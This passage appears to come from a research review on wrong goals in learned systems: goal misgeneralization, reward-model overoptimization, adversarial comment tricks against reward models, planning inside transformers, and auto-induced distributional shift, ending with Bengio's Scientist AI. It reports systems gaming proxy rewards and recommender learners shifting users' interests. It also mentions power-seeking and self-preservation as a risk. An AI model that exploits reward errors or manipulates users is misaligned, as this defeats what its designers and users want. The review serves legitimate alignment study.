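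### Two sets of weights for one customer

Shah and colleagues describe a simple flight-booking assistant. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night (1 for yes, 0 for no), then books the flight with the highest score. The true weights for its user, Alice, are [−1, −5, −3], but the assistant happens to learn [1, −5, 2]. The table shows how both sets of weights score the flights in the two lists Alice chose from in training and in an invented third list.

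| List | Price | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 (Alice's choice) | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Training 1 | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Training 1 | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Training 2 (Alice's choice) | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
| Training 2 | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| Training 2 | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |
| New list | 5 | 0 | No | −5 | 5 |
| New list | 8 | 0 | No | −8 | 8 |
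| New list | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights pick Alice's flight from each training list. On the new list, the assistant books the expensive night flight, which Alice likes least.

The weights can differ so much because Alice's choices require only that s ≤ 3c, s ≤ n − c and s ≤ n + c, where c, s and n are the weights for price, stops and night flying. If s = −5 and c is either −1 or 1, these conditions reduce to n ≥ −4, so the weight for night flying could be −3, 2 or 200. Alice chose a non-stop night flight both times, so her choices show that she strongly dislikes stops but not whether she likes flying at night.

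Armstrong and Mindermann's result that many rewards fit the same behaviour depends on not knowing how the system turns rewards into choices. Here we know that the assistant picks the highest score, and the ambiguity comes only from having too few examples. If Alice chose once between a cheap daytime flight and an expensive night flight, both non-stop, her choice would rule out the bad weights.

"Wrong goal" describes this assistant more literally than it describes the cow classifier, because an engineer can read the assistant's objective, see that two of its three weights have the wrong sign, and replace them without changing the part that chooses. One can still say that the assistant has a false belief about what Alice likes, since the weights are also its model of her.

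### The value function in CoinRun

The flight assistant always acts on its own scores, but agents trained by reinforcement learning often contain a scorer that they need not follow. In the CoinRun network, the scorer is the value function, or critic, which estimates future reward. The output that chooses moves is called the actor. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to evaluate the actor's moves, but after training the actor chooses moves without using those estimates.

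Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When the researchers mapped which parts of the image influenced the estimate, the end wall showed at least as much influence as the coin.

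The actor's behavior did not match the critic's estimates. In a typical episode with a permeable end wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An agent following the critic would have stayed there or come back, but this one always ran on through the wall. Langosco and colleagues say the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

The two outputs could disagree because the agent never went past the wall during training, so "go right" and "go to the wall" led to the same moves.

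Because of this mismatch, inspecting an agent's scorer to find its goal can mislead. Someone who inspected only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall, and would have been wrong every time. Correcting the critic might not correct the agent's behavior either. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value function.

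It is less clear that the critic itself had a wrong goal. A value function predicts how much reward the agent will receive, and the training algorithm corrects wrong predictions. At a wall with no coin, the critic predicts a reward that will not come, which is more like a false belief than a wrong desire. A reward model's score is different because training uses it as the policy's reward.

### High accuracy, bad behaviour

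In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when an agent learns from such a score. Their three simulated robot tasks were reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task they wrote a true reward function, used it to label 52,326 pairs of recorded movements, and trained a reward model on the labels. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

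| Task | New pairs the reward model ranked correctly | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Reinforcement learning had found a policy that scored well on the learned reward, so a failure to optimize does not explain the low success rate. When the researchers scored both policies with that reward, the worse policy in the feeding task received 277 points and the better one 124.

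In nearly all the movements recorded for the feeding robot, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. As the spoon moves from 30 cm in front of the mouth to 10 cm to 0, its distance from the mouth and its signed difference in position are the same three numbers, so a reward model can learn to give higher reward to lower values of either. If the spoon moves 10 cm behind the mouth, the distance is 10 cm but the signed difference is −10 cm. A model that uses the signed difference would score this higher than reaching the mouth. The robot's reward model had learned the signed difference, so it rewarded moving the spoon towards and even behind the person's head.

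In the reaching task, the reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that had reached the target. But it gave a very high score to an arm that folded and then spun fast, and the policy learned to do this. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint speed. Test accuracy was a poor predictor of policy quality throughout, and some reward models with over 99% accuracy still produced bad policies.

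Tien and colleagues call this "reward misidentification" and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization, where the correct reward is present throughout training. The distinction applies to their policies, because these never received the correct reward. It does not apply to their reward models, which received correct labels in these experiments. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls much the same problem "reward confusion" and discusses it alongside goal misgeneralization because both involve a model relying on a spurious correlation.

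### Optimizing a score too far

Language models can exploit errors in a reward model too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much this harms performance. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels.

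They optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy scores change the language model itself. With either method, the gold score rose at first and then fell as optimization continued, even though the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

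R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model usually writes. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. Larger proxies and more training data generally gave better results.

Random error in the proxy does not easily explain the fall. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality of an answer plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then truly 2 points better on average, and one that scores 8 points above is 4 points better. Only half of the apparent gain is real, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues infer that either the noise has a different form or there is another cause, such as a correlation that holds for ordinary answers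 but not for extreme ones. Their curve does not show what the proxy was rewarding instead, so it is weaker evidence of a coherent wrong goal than the misplaced spoon.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models, including a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M). In a simplified model, they also proved that the gain over unselected answers can never exceed

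σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the probability that a given answer is a candidate for a given prompt. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by less than 40%.

### Changed wording, length and subject

Optimization can push a reward model outside its training distribution. Researchers can also do this directly, by editing the answers it scores or testing it on comparisons from another source.

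Wu and colleagues ran ten leading reward models on RewardBench, a standard test made of pairs of answers, after editing the pairs in ways that should not change which answer is better. When another language model paraphrased the text, the accuracy of one widely used reward model with 8 billion parameters fell from 91% to 75%. In the test's mathematics problems, the correct solution always gave its final answer in a box and the wrong one always gave it under a heading, which was an accidental clue. Swapping the two formats cut the same model's accuracy from 95% to 73%, though another model's accuracy did not fall. The format plays the role of the grass here, but the first model must also have used the mathematics, since a rule based only on format would have scored 0%.

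A test with code had a much larger effect. The researchers added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one. Comments do not affect what a program does. Even so, the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters fell from 96% to 10%, and eight of the ten models scored below chance. When both programs had "# bad" on every line, the smaller model still chose correctly 90% of the time.

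Among models that only judge their inputs, this is one of the closest fits to Shah and colleagues' definition. The model could still tell good code from bad, without tuning, when the comments did not conflict with the code, so it had the capability the intended task required. It failed at that task when the comments did conflict, but it did well at another task, choosing the program labelled "good" in 90% of pairs. One objection is that this other task is close to trivial. Another is that a reader who trusts the programmer would take such comments as evidence, which would mean the model was gullible and did not have a wrong goal. The researchers also designed the comments to confuse the models, so the result does not show how often such errors occur in normal use.

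Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, a collection of judgments about which of two answers is more helpful. The model ranked 79.3% of new pairs from HelpSteer3 correctly, but only 61.0% of pairs from Anthropic Helpful, another collection with the same general purpose. A similar model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored 72.6% on that collection.

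The preferred answers averaged 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. In Anthropic Helpful, the preferred answer was longer in 59% of pairs, so the model's 61.0% was barely better than always choosing the longer answer. In three collections about harmlessness, the preferred answer was longer in only 34% to 43% of pairs, so always choosing the longer answer would do worse than chance. The link between length and quality therefore varies between settings, and Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that such variation is a sign of a spurious correlation.

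These figures do not prove that the model relied on length. Le and colleagues note that the collections differ in prompts, style and how preferences were judged. Part of the drop may reflect disagreement about what makes a good answer rather than an error by the reward model.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust to what each user asks for. Each test item has four answers in different styles and prompts that suit only one of them. For example, one prompt about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest rate of picking the right answer out of four was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. The model that did best on pairs scored 73.1% on chat and 65.9% on reasoning. These scores look more like limited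 ability than a wrong goal, unless further tests show that the models favour the same style whatever the prompt requests.

### One error with two descriptions

Training a language model with a reward model takes two training runs, and an error in the reward model looks different in each. Suppose the people who judged the answers always preferred the more accurate one, which also happened to be longer. The reward model learns to prefer length, and the language model then learns to write long, inaccurate answers.

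| | Training the reward model | Training the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | People's choices between answers | The reward model's scores |
| Is the feedback correct? | Yes, but it fits several rules | No, it is too high for long answers |
| Result on new prompts, judged by that feedback | Poor | Good |
| Usual description | Misgeneralization | Misspecified reward |

The row about results is based on a test by Langosco and colleagues. A model with a misspecified reward does something unintended that still scores highly on that reward, while a model that has misgeneralized its goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. The reward model gives the long, inaccurate answers high scores, but the original judges would prefer accurate ones.

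Shah and colleagues explain the same contrast using three objectives: the one the designers want, the one they use in training, and the one that best describes the resulting behaviour. A gap between the first two is often called outer misalignment, and a gap between the last two is called inner misalignment. The preference for length is inner misalignment for the reward model and outer misalignment for the language model.

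A distribution shift also links the two runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference in how well a reward model predicts preferences between its training distribution and the optimized policy's answers. The cow classifier fails only when someone happens to photograph a cow on a beach, but optimization favours the answers that the reward model overrates. Collecting new human comparisons of these answers can address both problems, because it gives the reward model the missing examples and corrects the scores that the language model learns from.

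The double description holds only if the human judges' choices were right. If the judges preferred long answers, the reward model learned their preference accurately, and the feedback was misspecified. The language model's behaviour alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

### The scorer, the policy or the system

A reward model that scores the wrong thing seems, by itself, to have a wrong standard rather than a wrong goal, because it ranks answers but does nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highly. On Butlin's account, it lacks a goal for the same reason a classifier does.

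Best-of-n sampling adds a search. The whole system writes many answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so it fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. It is not quite a mesa-optimizer, because engineers wrote the search and training produced only the objective. The system has the wrong goal because the reward model scores the wrong thing. If the engineers replace the reward model with a better one, the system immediately chooses better answers, without any change to the language model. The flight assistant works the same way.

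After reinforcement learning, the language model would keep writing long answers even if the engineers deleted the reward model. Replacing the reward model would have no effect until they trained the language model again. If anything has a wrong goal at that point, it is the language model, which acquired the goal by training with the reward model. That goal may also differ from what the reward model scores, since the CoinRun actor learned a different proxy from the critic that helped to train it.

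Direct alignment algorithms train the language model on people's choices without first training a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimization occurs with these methods too, and follows much the same curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Models with less capacity relied more heavily on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not solve the problem. If the people's choices were correct, "misspecified reward" no longer describes the error, because there is no separate reward model that could be faulty. The same long answers would then count only as misgeneralization, so which description applies depends partly on whether the engineers trained a separate reward model.

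## Language models and other predictors that may compute with an objective inside

Before engineers train a language model on people's preferences, they train it to predict text. The model takes in part of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. A model with only this training is much like a classifier with many thousands of labels, but it is far larger than the cow classifier and might carry out a search to make its prediction. Such a search could give the model a goal under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, even though the model takes no actions.

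### What a search looks like from inside

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, worked out how a small transformer, the design behind most language models, carries out one kind of search. Its task was to find paths through branching trees with 16 points. Each input listed the tree's connections in random order, then named a goal and a starting point, the root. The network had to predict the path from the root to the goal, one point at a time. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

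The network works backwards from the goal. It copies the goal to the position where it must answer, and each later layer finds the connection leading to the last point reached and adds the point above it. If the path is 1, 4, 9, 12, the layers start from 12 and add 9, then 4, then 1, so the network answers 4, the next point after 1. With six layers, the network can take at most five steps back. For longer paths, it also works backwards from other points and joins the pieces. The researchers checked this account by swapping a layer's output between pairs of trees that should produce the same output if the account was right. For paths of up to five steps, the swaps left performance almost unchanged.

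This network represents a goal explicitly, but the goal comes from the prompt and changes with it. Each point also has only one point above it, so the network never has to compare options as it works backwards. To show that a predictor had its own objective, researchers would need to find an objective that stays the same across prompts and that the network uses to rank alternatives. They would also need to show that altering this objective changes the predictions.

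Reinforcement learning has produced a network that comes closer to this. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its network stores planned moves in particular groups of activations called channels. It extends each plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and when a path runs into an obstacle, it erases the last few steps so that another path can replace it. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 planning channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The target squares play the same role in every puzzle, so the objective does not depend on a prompt.

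The policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero is an intermediate case, because it outputs moves but was trained to predict how often a separate search program would examine each move. Earlier researchers had found that the network looks ahead to later moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the move the network would have chosen after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which it had the winning move at a middle layer but not in its final output. Its look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers pushed the network's activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

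In 97.0% of these puzzles, Leela's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. As with the CoinRun agent, whose critic and actor were inconsistent about the wall, someone who found the part of the network that evaluates positions could still mispredict what the network would do.

### Fitting a rule while reading

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) make the most direct claim that training on prediction alone can produce an optimizer, in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained transformers on sequences of vectors (lists of numbers). In the simplest version, each vector was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus some noise. The matrix was fixed within each sequence, but every sequence had a new random one, so the network could not memorize it and had to work it out from the part of the sequence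 it had already read.

Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that the network does this by reducing an error of its own:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

Here the sᵢ are the vectors so far, Φ is the current estimate of the matrix, and the sum covers every pair of neighbouring vectors. For example, suppose the vectors are just the single numbers 1, 2 and 4. If the estimate starts at 0 and each step moves it by 0.1 times the slope of the error, it rises to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. The prediction for the next number rises from 4 to 6 to 7 and approaches 8. The network's parameters stay fixed throughout, because the estimate exists only in its activations.

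The researchers proved that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out exactly one such step. When they trained a one-layer network, its weights and errors matched this construction almost perfectly. The evidence for full transformers is less direct. As the sequence grew longer, the errors of a seven-layer network fell in nearly the same way as the errors of seven steps of a more efficient version of the procedure. A simple decoder could also read the next vector more accurately from later layers, as one would expect if each layer improved the estimate.

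Researchers dispute whether language models work like this. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) criticized earlier papers, including one by von Oswald's group, that had trained transformers explicitly to solve regression problems from examples. They pointed out that gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, whereas the language model LLaMA-7B changed its answers when they reordered the examples in its prompt. They also calculated that in a model of that size, some of the hand-built weight matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, unlike real ones. Von Oswald and colleagues answer part of this criticism in their later experiments, where they trained networks only to predict the next item. But every training sequence still required this kind of fitting, and they describe their result as a toy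 model.

Other small transformers learn different procedures. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer networks on sequences of ten symbols in which each symbol's probability depended only on the symbol before it. When the training sequences came from few sources, the network learned to identify the source and retrieve its stored probabilities. When they came from many, it learned to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and count what had followed them. Neither procedure improves an estimate step by step, but counting also gives the probabilities that best fit the sequence, so someone who saw only the outputs could describe the network as minimizing an error.

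*The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports that when language models learn from examples in a prompt, they behave like both gradient descent and a method that copies the labels of the most similar examples. This behavior is consistent with several explanations. Some small predictors contain a learned optimization procedure, but nobody has established that language models generally rely on one.

### Whether a fitting procedure is a goal

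Hubinger and colleagues' definition, read literally, covers the procedure that von Oswald and colleagues found, because the procedure searches through possible matrices for one with a low error. But the error only measures how well a matrix fits the vectors the network has already received. The procedure doesn't rank predictions by their effects, and influencing the next vector would not lower the error. It is more like a way of forming beliefs than a desire for some outcome.

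Even so, a fitting procedure can optimize the wrong objective. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained networks a new task, in which the sequence alternated between questions and answers (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on). The networks had learned to treat every item as the cause of the next, so with ten questions and answers they fitted the ten correct pairs and nine meaningless ones, such as y₁ with x₂. Their performance suffered, but it improved considerably when the researchers tuned a single separator token and placed it between the pairs.

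This example comes close to meeting both the strict definition and Shah and colleagues' definition. The network has an internal objective, fits it competently, and needs only brief tuning to do the intended task better. One objection is that its makers had never trained it on questions and answers, so the intended goal changed along with the data. The wrong objective is also harmless because it concerns only how to read a list of numbers.

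### Planning a rhyme

Researchers have looked for something more like a goal in language models that write rhyming verse, since a good line has to lead up to its last word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning a word when a single representation inside it causes it both to produce that word later and to choose earlier words that prepare for it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires an effect on the words in between. Reading a future word from a model's activations is not enough, because one could do that with a model that always outputs the same word.

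In their simplest test, Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models the phrase "Someone who handles financial records is". The best continuation is "an accountant", so a model has to predict the noun in advance to choose "an" over "a". Of the models whose internals they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Switching off its features for words like "accountant" made "an" less likely, and boosting the same kind of features in smaller models corrected many of their mistakes.

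The models planned much less in verse. When the researchers boosted the features for a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But they mostly did not build the line around it, since the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the words the model would have written without the boost.

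Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of models. In the largest model of each family, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme up to 63% of the time, but the replacement had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept using the activations at the last word of the first line. A researcher who had only read the activations would have concluded that all three models had a plan at the line break.

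A planned rhyme, like the goal in the tree experiment, comes from the prompt and disappears with it. Human poets plan their rhymes, so a model that predicts their poems well may have to represent such plans without having any lasting aim. None of these experiments could have detected a lasting aim, since each looked for a particular word or sound. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that finding a hidden goal might require tracing the causes of broader behaviour, such as a refusal or a recommendation, and note that few researchers have tried this.

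The main Qwen-3 experiments also used models that were further trained to follow instructions, so they don't isolate the effects of training on prediction. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that training on prediction alone does little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" during this training, it is still given the correct "an" before it predicts the next word, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs does have to continue from its mistakes.

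### A question about the number 6

The language model Gopher's parameters had not changed since its original training when it generated a question about the value of 6. The ten sample dialogues in the prompt served as the training examples, and they were as ambiguous as the cow photos. Each expression had two unknowns, so at least three rules fit all ten dialogues: before answering, ask for each unknown, ask exactly two questions, or ask at least one question.

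Shah and colleagues tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns. It handled one and three unknowns correctly, which rules out the goal of asking exactly two questions. It failed only when there were no unknowns, so they describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. The prompt had told it to give the value once all the variables were known, so the examples outweighed an explicit instruction.

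Whether Gopher's reply is a mistake depends on what one takes its task to be. In all ten dialogues, the computer's first reply was a question, so someone asked to predict the eleventh could reasonably guess another question. "What's 6?" may be quite a good prediction of text, but it is a mistake when people use Gopher as a calculator. Gopher was originally trained to predict text, and the people who wrote the prompt later wanted it to be a helpful calculator.

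In the dialogue, unlike in the cow classifier's task, the model's output also affects its next input. Gopher outputs a question, the user replies, and Gopher uses the reply. It outputs three questions before answering when there are three unknowns, and one when there is one. This is a modest version of what Nagel called plasticity, reaching the same end by different routes. But as with the lunar lander, the appearance of a goal may come from repeating a simple step, in this case predicting the next line of a transcript.

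On Butlin's account, Gopher does not become an agent by taking part in a dialogue, because its training never gave it credit for asking questions that led to useful replies. Kenton and colleagues' test would be to change what the questions achieve. If users stopped replying, a system that asked questions to get information should eventually try something else, while a predictor would continue as such transcripts usually do. The experiment did not include this test, but under either description the user had to answer a pointless question.

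### Predictors that change their own data

The usual theory of supervised learning assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the data it sees later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied what happens when they do. For example, a news site might train a system to predict what its users will click. The system can score better by predicting more accurately, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the opportunity to change users a hidden incentive if the learner doesn't act on it.

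They built a simple test in which a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with an average of 0. The best prediction is 0 for each if the learner ignores its effect on later data. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting 0 gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting 0 for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second raises the second's average squared error to about 1.25 but removes the first's, so the total falls to about 1.25. This reduction begins only in the round after the learner first predicts more than 0.5.

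Ordinary gradient descent did not find this strategy, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the error in the current round. The researchers then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to predict more than 0.5 had easier data and lower errors, so the method copied them. With large populations, the learners often ended up influencing their data, although the loss was unchanged.

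The learner in this test consists of two stored numbers, too few to hold an internal search or a represented objective, but training can still shape it to influence what it will have to predict. Inspecting its internals would reveal nothing suspicious, since the behavior comes from how the outer training loop selected which learners to keep. Engineers select in a similar way when they run several versions of a recommender system and keep whichever does best with live users.

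Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the system more accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. This happened only among learners with accuracy above 60%. The simulation guaranteed that recommendations would change users to some extent, so it can't show how large the effect would be on a real site.

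Their remedy was to keep moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner made the data easier, another would get the benefit. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation. Making learners short-sighted did not fully solve the problem either. In a game where cooperating lowers reward now but raises it in the next round, a short-sighted reinforcement learner still mostly cooperated in three of five runs, apparently because it had learned that cooperation and good results went together.

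This is a misspecified objective rather than goal misgeneralization, because the loss didn't distinguish between predicting accurately, which the designers wanted, and making the data easier to predict. But the result removes one reason to think predictors are safe, which was that they couldn't lower their loss by influencing the world.

### A scientist without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that developers should build powerful predictors instead of powerful agents. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, has a world model that generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Scientist AI would help human scientists and check the actions of other AI systems, blocking any that seemed too likely to cause harm.

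Bengio and colleagues fear wrong goals mainly because an agent with almost any goal may find it useful to preserve itself and gain power. A system that only estimates probabilities has no outcome to protect. They also want to train such a system to explain what people say and do rather than imitate them, because imitation could teach it human self-interest and dishonesty.

Bengio and colleagues propose to address the cow problem by considering several theories at once. If the shape rule and the background rule explain the training photos equally well and start with equal weight, the system should give a cow on a beach a 50% probability of being a cow. An ordinary classifier might confidently answer "camel". They add that their training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the system closer to the right probabilities.

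One difficulty is that the two rules may not start with equal weight. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that learning can favour a simple, unintended solution over a more accurate one. They use a result from Bayesian statistics in which the preferred solution is, approximately, the one with the lowest value of

nℓ + λ log n

where n is the number of examples, ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a few unusual photos give the background rule a loss of 0.01 and the shape rule a loss of 0, but their complexities are 10 and 50. With 1,000 photos, the background rule scores about 79 and the shape rule about 345, so the background rule wins easily. With 100,000 photos, the scores are about 1,115 and 576, and the shape rule wins.

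The result is about a network's parameters, not theories in a world model, and it is only a rough guide to ordinary training. But it suggests that keeping several theories helps only if the true one starts with a reasonable weight. The single best solution is also the correct probability given the data and those starting weights, so it may be far from the truth. A real Scientist AI would approximate that solution with neural networks, which could take shortcuts of their own.

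Another objection is that a predictor could acquire agency or become part of an agent. To keep it from acquiring agency, Bengio and colleagues would fix the training objective so that it doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the world. That removes the feedback that Krueger and colleagues' learners exploited. Bengio and colleagues would also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence. If publishing an election forecast would change the result, the system would predict how the election would go without the forecast. A second copy of the system could withhold any answer likely to have unethical effects.

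Having the system predict the imagined world removes the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts but makes the forecasts harder to check. Once a forecast is public, nobody can observe the election that would have happened without it. The system would have to learn about such cases from other evidence, and errors about them might go unnoticed for a long time.

These safeguards protect less against what other people build around the predictor. Suppose a laboratory asks the predictor which of 100 possible experiments is most likely to produce a certain drug, runs the top choice, adds the result to the data and asks again. The predictor still only estimates probabilities, but the loop as a whole selects actions for their results, much as best-of-n sampling turns a reward model into part of an optimizer. If the predictor has learned a shortcut, the loop will tend to select experiments whose chances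 of success the predictor overestimates. Bengio and colleagues want predictions to guide the design of experiments, so they can't forbid such loops entirely. They propose estimating the probability of harm from each proposed action and refusing those above a limit that people set. This depends on the predictor being right about harm in unfamiliar situations, where shortcuts are most likely to fail.
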